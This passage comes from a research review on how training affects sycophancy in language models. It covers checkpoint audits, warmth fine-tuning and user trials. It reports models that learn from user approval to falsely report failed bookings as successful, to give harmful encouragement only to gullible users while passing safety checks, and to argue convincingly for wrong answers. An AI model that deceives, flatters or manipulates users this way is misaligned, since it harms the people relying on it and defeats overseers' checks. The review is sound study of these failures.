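| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models. In every row, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it the same or lowered it in the other five.

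Tülu 3 scored 84.8% on the opinion test after SFT and 92.0% after preference training, so its SFT score was 92% of the later one. That ratio makes preference training look a little less important than it was, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. Counting only the excess over 50%, the model had reached about 83% of its later level by the end of SFT. The seven points added during preference training are a real increase, even if SFT contributed more.

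The social test is the most relevant to warmth, and it shows the clearest effect of SFT. Scores rose by roughly 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT, then changed by four points or less during preference training. The models mainly became more likely to validate users' feelings and avoid direct guidance. The base models already often accepted questionable premises. A model can therefore learn to be reassuring and evasive from example answers, without anyone rating its answers.

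OLMo 3's biggest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage scores answers by checks such as whether they solve a problem. The cause of the increase is unclear, but a developer who looks only for problems in the human ratings could miss a large change elsewhere.

The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing activity along this direction made open-ended answers clearly more sycophantic in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but hardly more so in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction.

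Examples from SFT and preference training activated the sycophancy direction about equally on average, but SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, depending on the model. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. Those datasets often contained personas and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly represent a friendly tone. In all three families, answers that raters preferred activated the direction more than answers they rejected. Preference training therefore favoured sycophancy, at least by this measure, but the models had already seen a lot of it during SFT.

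Despite these results, human preferences could still be a source of the flattery. Larger commercial models that had already been trained on preferences wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data. If those models had learned to flatter from human ratings, SmolLM3 and the others could have learned to do the same by imitating them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the commercial models' training data is secret.

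### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", then measured whether the model's answer changed and how much the suggestion affected its probabilities.

Suppose that a model prefers the right answer and the user suggests a wrong one. The model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

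lead = log(P(right) / P(suggested))

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a model that assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 10% to the suggested one has a lead of about 2.1, so a push of 2.5 changes its answer. Another model that assigns them 98% and 0.5% has a lead of about 5.3, so the same push doesn't change its answer. The second model looks more independent, although the suggestion influenced it just as much.

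Later training made the models much firmer. The typical lead grew two to twenty times, depending on the model family and the questions, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test by becoming more certain of all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and they gave more to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger described as almost always wrong. Later training kept most of this ranking. Across the comparisons the researchers chose, the base model and the finished model trained from it ranked the same source or wording higher in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the effect was unrelated to trust, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

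The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. Yao and colleagues used the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no argument or alternative answer. The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and most of these models also gave up some of the answers they held most firmly. When the user named a wrong answer instead, models that had been through SFT or later training switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right.

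This habit also appeared before preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave way most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. So we can infer little from the fact that a model had preference training unless we know what the preferences rewarded.

These results seem to conflict with the factual test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where base models often gave way. But the pushback in that test included arguments and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence, just as it does a professor's claim in the prompt. The two studies also graded answers differently. Other disagreements are harder to explain. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small base models gave up their answers about half the time when challenged without any argument, and another in which models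 became more likely to give way mainly during preference training.

### How the findings fit together

Raters can have a bias towards agreement even if preference training adds little to a particular model's sycophancy. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, if raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 59% of the time, the standard reward model gives the agreeing answer an advantage of about 0.36 points. If a model already agrees 80% of the time, weak optimisation (β = 1) would raise this to about 85%, and optimisation three times as strong would raise it to about 92%.

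The example is only an illustration, because it treats every agreeing answer as equal and uses the 59% from pairs where much of the agreement was warranted. But it shows that a modest bias could produce the small increases seen in some of the open models and a larger increase in a model trained harder. The same bias could also produce no increase if the preference data contained enough good corrections.

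Developers can change how much a finished model agrees with users without training it further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph user profile before a message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. It rose by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people and the messages were designed to tempt the models, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller. An assistant that remembers a baker's dream of leaving her job might still be less likely to warn her about the rent.

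None of these studies isolates the effect of human ratings. The audits describe choices people had already made, and each new stage of training changes several things at once, including the data and the training method. The checkpoint results come mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues found that suggestions in a prompt had similar effects on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they tested objections in conversation only on the smaller models.

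These public datasets also lack the signals that a company with millions of users would be most tempted to train on: thumbs-up ratings from everyday use of a commercial assistant, how long people stayed, and whether they came back. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest substitute, although its voters compare two answers instead of reacting to one.

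## Experiments that train models for warmth or approval

A finished assistant has gone through too many changes for anyone to tell which of them made it flatter people. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training copies of one model in ways that differ in a single respect, then asking every copy the same questions. In some experiments the copies learn to imitate warm text, while in others they receive a reward when someone approves of their answers. Only the reward experiments test approval directly, but the imitation experiments can show how a warmer style affects a model's accuracy.

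### Imitating warm replies

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. They balanced the selection across requests for facts, advice, creative writing and technical help, requests that ChatGPT had refused, and everything else. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same.

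The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. After two passes through the data, the models were clearly warmer, as measured by both human raters and an automatic score. The score compares how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after words such as "The stranger said".

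Each original model and its warm copy then answered 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. They answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The warm copies had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

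*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a press release about the experiment, gives an example. Asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there". It was vague even though the user had expressed no doubt about the landings for it to agree with.

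The researchers also asked the same questions with a sentence or two added, in which the user mentioned a feeling, described their relationship with the model, said how much was at stake, or suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
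| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was therefore about 60% wider when the user was sad than when the user just asked the question. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. If the same holds for advice, the baker is more likely to get a bad answer if she writes that she is miserable in her job than if she sends only her budget.

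### Why the headline says 10 to 30 points

The paper's abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the average gap on plain questions, across all the models and question sets, was 7.43 points. Even with a false belief and an emotion added, the average gap was only 12.1 points, so the upper part of the range must come from particular models on particular kinds of question. Those are bad cases, and a typical user would see a smaller increase.

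The press release also misreports the percentage points as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, it has risen by 10 points, but the model makes 100% more mistakes. On plain questions the average relative increase was about 60%, because the original models made few errors on some of the sets. The abstract's range therefore overstates the usual effect, and the press release understates it. The most useful figures for the effect of warmth training on these models are the rises in error rate of 7 points on plain questions and 11 or 12 points when the user is sad or mistaken.

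### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it teaches. Four of the five warm models showed no sign of this and kept their scores on standard tests, but the fifth, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Answer length accounted for little of the average increase, which fell only from 7.43 points to 6.99 after adjusting for it. Warm answers were shorter than the originals, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors.

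The most important control was a cold version of the training. The researchers had the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. The cold style may have had its own advantages, though, because a model that learns to be direct is less likely to hedge about established facts such as the moon landings. A third copy trained on ChatGPT's original replies would have made the comparison more informative.

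Finally, the researchers told the same three models to be warm in a system prompt (instructions given to a model before a conversation), without training them for warmth. This also tended to increase errors, but less than training did and less consistently. The largest losses, up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated false beliefs.

### What imitation leaves unproved

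These models learned to copy a style that GPT-4o had written, without any reward based on human ratings. People rated the models' warmth only to check that the training had worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on warmth ratings. Raters might have disliked the vague answer about Apollo, and training on their ratings would then have discouraged it. But rewarding a model for seeming warm may also lead to more extreme behavior than imitation does, because imitation training only teaches a model to match its examples.

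The result is still surprising because the rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm language and accommodating behaviour occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so training for one also strengthens the other. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while rewriting the replies, and the models may have copied the softening. The researchers compared only 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals, which would probably have revealed frequent softening but could have missed rare cases.

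Their earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had a more strongly worded title. The final version says that such training "can reduce accuracy" and does not claim that every way of making a model warm will do so.

### Is warmth really the cause?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between training on warm rewrites and training on the original replies. They rebuilt the training data from the same public collection, expanded it to 15,870 conversations, and trained one copy of each model on each version. They used three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three, in percentage points.

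| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −13.3 | −8.0 |

Models trained on the replies without added warmth lost about as much accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and tests that ask a single factual question. Imitating older models may also have made the newer ones worse, since chatbots from 2023 or earlier wrote the replies.

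This seriously weakens the case for attributing all the errors in small models to warmth. It is less of a problem for the results on larger models, which stayed accurate after cold training on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as the other study, and they turned the medical and misconception questions into multiple choice, which leaves a model little room to be vague. Their test of sycophancy could hardly have detected any harm from warmth, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time.

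Their next experiment gives some evidence that warmth does harm. They collected 4,803 questions and prompts similar to those in the tests, and had GPT-4o answer them either warmly throughout or in a tone chosen for the subject: direct for mathematics, firm for users' mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With this better-matched data, most of the losses in accuracy shrank or disappeared. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the scores of the uniformly warm models fell by 23, 9 and 13 points, while those of the models with varied tones changed by −8, +20 and −6. The test has only 125 questions, so each figure is rough, but the models with varied tones did better in all three comparisons.

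The effect of a warm system prompt also varied by task. It lowered GPT-4o mini's general knowledge score from 73% to 62% but raised Llama 8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged the model to reason step by step. Warmth does not always come with a loss of safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that made every model tested warmer and improved safety, although general knowledge declined modestly.

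### Playing an agreeable character

Another way to change a model's manner is to have it play a character. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire about each character, then responded in character to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement.

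In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly to be expected, because the questionnaire's measure of agreeableness includes a preference for avoiding conflict.

In the same nine models, playing a character reduced agreement on average compared with playing no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant but 5% of the time in character, and nearly all of its characters, including agreeable ones, were less sycophantic than the assistant. A developer who replaced a bland assistant with a friendly, well-defined character might therefore get less sycophancy.

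The study provides no evidence about accuracy, because the messages were about opinions. The researchers classified the responses by matching keywords and patterns, which can misclassify polite disagreement. They also gave the models the characters through instructions rather than training, and instructions had weaker effects than training in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Rewarding answers that people believe

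Experiments that train models with rewards are closer to how developers use ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. Their models either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

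For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. The table shows how much more often people judged the trained model's answers to be correct, and how often they accepted wrong answers before and after training.

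| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers, but the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the original reward seemed to be the cause.

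However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in Wen and colleagues' code that made the training set-up unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But Wen and colleagues' figures are now weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes models mislead people, especially in the programming task, where the reward never involved a human judgement.

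The experiment also concerns a different impression from warmth. The models gained by seeming competent, because the judges had to decide whether an answer was correct and were not asked whether the model seemed kind.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly testing manipulative assistants on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

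The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, risky personal decisions and politics. The simulated users tended to approve of answers that pleased them at the time, even when the advice was harmful. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage bad decisions and endorse extreme opinions. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to report the booking as successful.

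It is not very surprising that a model learns harmful behaviour when every user rewards it, so the researchers made most users in the emotional support conversations reward sensible advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these few suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement while still treating everyone else appropriately, because this earned the most approval from both groups.

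Such a model would look safe in most checks. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to prevent the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler problems. In the booking conversations, for example, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

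The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, but it can't show how many real users are like that. Simulated users can also behave differently from people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, simulated users were highly sycophantic towards the model from their first reply, while real users grew only slightly more sycophantic during a conversation.

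### When the model can't tell users apart

In the 2% experiment, the model could identify susceptible users from their descriptions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when a model can't. They used a published method for training empathetic chatbots, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the method's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B on each mix.

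They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The forum's users had judged half the posters to be in the wrong. A reply, however kind, counted as an endorsement only if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and mentioned no fault of theirs.

The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault, and copies trained without validation-seekers endorsed 34–36%. The figure rose by three or four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training mix. The models had learned to endorse everyone more readily, including people unlike the validation-seekers who had rewarded endorsement.

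This could have happened because the models became worse at recognising fault. To check, the researchers used signal-detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. If a model endorses a share G of posters who were not at fault and a share F of those who were, then

discrimination = z(G) − z(F)

threshold = −(z(G) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, giving a discrimination of 0.69 and a threshold of 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered the threshold by 0.46 and, if anything, raised discrimination slightly, by 0.12. The model could still tell the two groups apart, but it was much more willing to tell posters in either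 group that they had done nothing wrong. Applied to the original model's figures, these changes would raise the endorsement rates to about 79% for posters who were not at fault and 50% for those who were.

Asking the model for honesty gave little or no protection. In the copies trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 13 points when the posters only told their story and by 11 when they also asked the model to say if they were wrong. If the baker asked for a frank answer about whether she was wrong to hide her plans from her husband, a model trained this way might reassure her anyway, because other users had rewarded it for reassuring them.

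When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the model in the 2% experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most of the others. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by telling the model who wants reassurance.

The effect shrank but persisted when the researchers replaced emotions as the reward with another model's rating of the whole conversation, under a rubric that did not mention agreement. Among posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and with none fell from 17 points to 13. The rated conversations still showed how pleased the users sounded, which probably explains why so much of the effect remained.

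Like Williams and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used only simulated users, and most of their results come from one small model. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mix with 50% validation-seekers and found a similar increase in approval, but one Llama copy trained without such users became more approving too. Separately, they compared publicly released empathetic models with the models they were built from. Five of the six usable empathetic models gave more endorsements than their originals to at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. The models differ from their originals in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

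Rewarding empathy directly may also make a model less accurate. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues trained a 7B model with a reward mainly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and its honesty about its own beliefs got worse.

### Telling a judge what to value

A developer can also create this kind of reward by accident, through the written instructions for an LLM judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this at Meta with 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they used one rubric that rewarded answers showing it and another that rewarded answers showing its opposite. The supportiveness and social harmony rubrics both openly rewarded agreement. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

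They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each of the 40 rubrics, using reinforcement learning on ordinary user prompts, then tested how often the copies agreed inappropriately. The average rate was 39.88% for copies trained with rubrics that favoured the values and 36.93% for those trained with rubrics that favoured their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. In all 20 pairs, the copy trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

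A third kind of judge, which was neutral and had no particular value to promote, produced a rate of 37.89%. Rewarding the values therefore added only about 2 points to that rate, and the remaining point of the difference came from rewarding their opposites. Empathy was a partial exception, because even the copy trained against it agreed inappropriately slightly more often than the average under the neutral judge.

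The researchers had picked these 20 values from about 3,600 found in real conversations with AI because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they picked another 20 at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also used only one small model and one training method, and larger models may respond differently.

Longer training might have produced a bigger effect. The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when the researchers stopped at 1,000.

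## Trials with users: what agreeable and companionable AI does to people

In most of the reward experiments, language models played the users, so the results can't show how an agreeable assistant affects a person who takes its advice. Other researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable versions of an assistant. They asked participants what they thought of the assistant, as a developer would, and how they judged their own behaviour and what they planned to do. The longer trials also measured how participants were doing weeks later.

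### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and several small open models, and compared the answers with advice from Reddit users and professional columnists.

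Their headline result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. People endorsed the actions 39% of the time, while a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models, with an average of 87%. The gap is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the 49% as a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58%.

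These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed the user's actions or clearly disapproved of them. Most replies did neither. The counts in the preprint give these shares of all replies:

| Source of advice | Endorsed | Disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

By this count, the models still endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the difference in criticism was larger. People openly disapproved in about one in five replies, and the models in about one in 30. A reply that helped the baker write her resignation letter without comment would count as neither endorsement nor disapproval.

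The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask who was at fault in a conflict. Forum users had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. All these tests took place between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's argument that people are often sycophantic too, and that popular Reddit comments and expert advice may not resemble real social life. Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen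 judges with no stake in the conflict, and found similar results with online crowdworkers instead.

Meng has a point, since the baker's best friend might take her side as readily as any chatbot. This weakens the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people in general, but it doesn't affect the later experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

### Affirmation and willingness to apologise

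Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, people had an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o about a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a brother or sister off a guest list. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

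Afterwards, people rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much affirmation changed these ratings compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
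| Imagined conflict, with tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with source label also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about a conflict from their own lives. Even there, people who received affirmation felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

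Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality across the experiments. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they trusted the affirming AI 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Training on any of these ratings would have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

People did not seem to notice that the AI was taking their side. In written comments after the live chat, 7% of people who used the affirming model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the disapproving one. But the affirming model mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than one reply in ten, much less often than the disapproving model. The researchers suggest that this kept users focused on themselves.

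In the label experiment, people who were told that a human had written the reply rated its quality higher and trusted it more than people who knew it came from an AI, in line with the earlier studies of feeling heard. But affirmation swayed both groups about equally, so people can rate an AI lower and still be influenced by it. Those who thought their adviser was more objective were swayed more, though the researchers did not control how objective it seemed.

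### The same verdict in a warmer tone

The tone experiment (study 2a) comes closest to separating warmth from flattery. In one of its stories, a man tells his parents that his wife is pregnant during a family Christmas at the home of a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Each participant who got this story read one of four replies, which said either that he had done nothing wrong or that he had, in either a neutral or a warm style. Both warm replies opened with "Hey there", and the one that said he had done wrong ended with a promise of support and a heart.

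An assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's judgement. When the reply disapproved, a warm style was estimated to raise people's feeling of being in the right by 0.15 points, with a plausible range from −0.16 to 0.47. Affirmation raised it by about two points, whether the style was warm or machine-like. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to protect users from the effect of affirmation.

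Tone may have mattered more for the ratings. The published estimates give the following advantage for affirmation over disapproval within each style, in points:

| Rating | Neutral style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

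When the AI replied in a neutral tone, people clearly preferred to hear that they were right. A warm tone removed most of that preference, because it raised the ratings of disapproving replies but not of affirming ones. These estimates have wide margins of error, and after correcting for the number of tests, the researchers report only the difference in trust in the AI's integrity as significant.

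If the pattern is real, people rate criticism lower partly because it sounds cold. Ratings would then encourage flattery less in an assistant that already corrects people kindly, as the simple model of helpfulness and warmth predicts.

The experiment doesn't completely separate tone from content. The neutral disapproving reply called the man's actions "poorly thought out", while the warm version said the news "might have felt a bit insensitive". The neutral affirming reply also had some warmth, since it praised him for being thoughtful and told him not to feel guilty.

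These results are compatible with the finding that training models to sound warm makes them less accurate. Cheng and colleagues fixed the verdict before changing the tone, whereas training changes the model that reaches the verdict. A warm style can therefore be harmless when the content is already fixed, but training for it can still be risky if the model also learns to give more agreeable answers.

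### Compared with a neutral assistant

The main weakness of these three experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues point out that neutral replies are hard to write because people often took supposedly neutral ones as approval. In the live chat, the disapproving model also criticised people whatever they had done, and some of them may have had nothing to apologise for.

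The experiments also measured intentions more than behaviour. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, who was imaginary. Half of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproving ones.

A later set of studies included a neutral assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those given an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The three AIs had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views.

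People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more understood than those who talked to the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI had no memory between conversations. But they didn't feel better understood by other people, and they didn't become more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

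They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers think this happened because the AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. That explanation is less certain than the difference, because it relies on correlations between people's answers.

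In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral AI did. This suggests that disapproval may account for part of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. However, people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

Another 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would see a clear preference for the sycophantic version but not the reasons people gave.

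### A month with a companionable AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested friendliness over a longer period. They changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B as it produced each reply, rather than its instructions, to control how strongly it tried to build a relationship with the user through jokes, simulated emotion, personal confessions and signs of interest in the person.

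The researchers first trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model towards relationship-seeking replies when added to its activity and away from them when subtracted. They set the strength of the shift by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and +1. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half discussed government policy.

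The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Except in the last row, the differences are in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for relationship-seeking AI |
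| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for relationship-seeking AI |
| Emotional health at the end | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only before and after |

Liking the AI, wanting its company and benefiting from it therefore did not go together. Over the weeks, people found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging and warmed to the more reserved one. They nevertheless became sadder about ending their conversations, and those with the relationship-seeking AI were more likely to say that they would seek AI companionship in future. That group felt a little better straight after each conversation, but this effect faded too, and by the end they were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than the other group.

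Users rated the assistant highest, and became most attached to it, when it was moderately relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version put some people off. This is another reason to doubt that a developer can keep improving an assistant by making it warmer.

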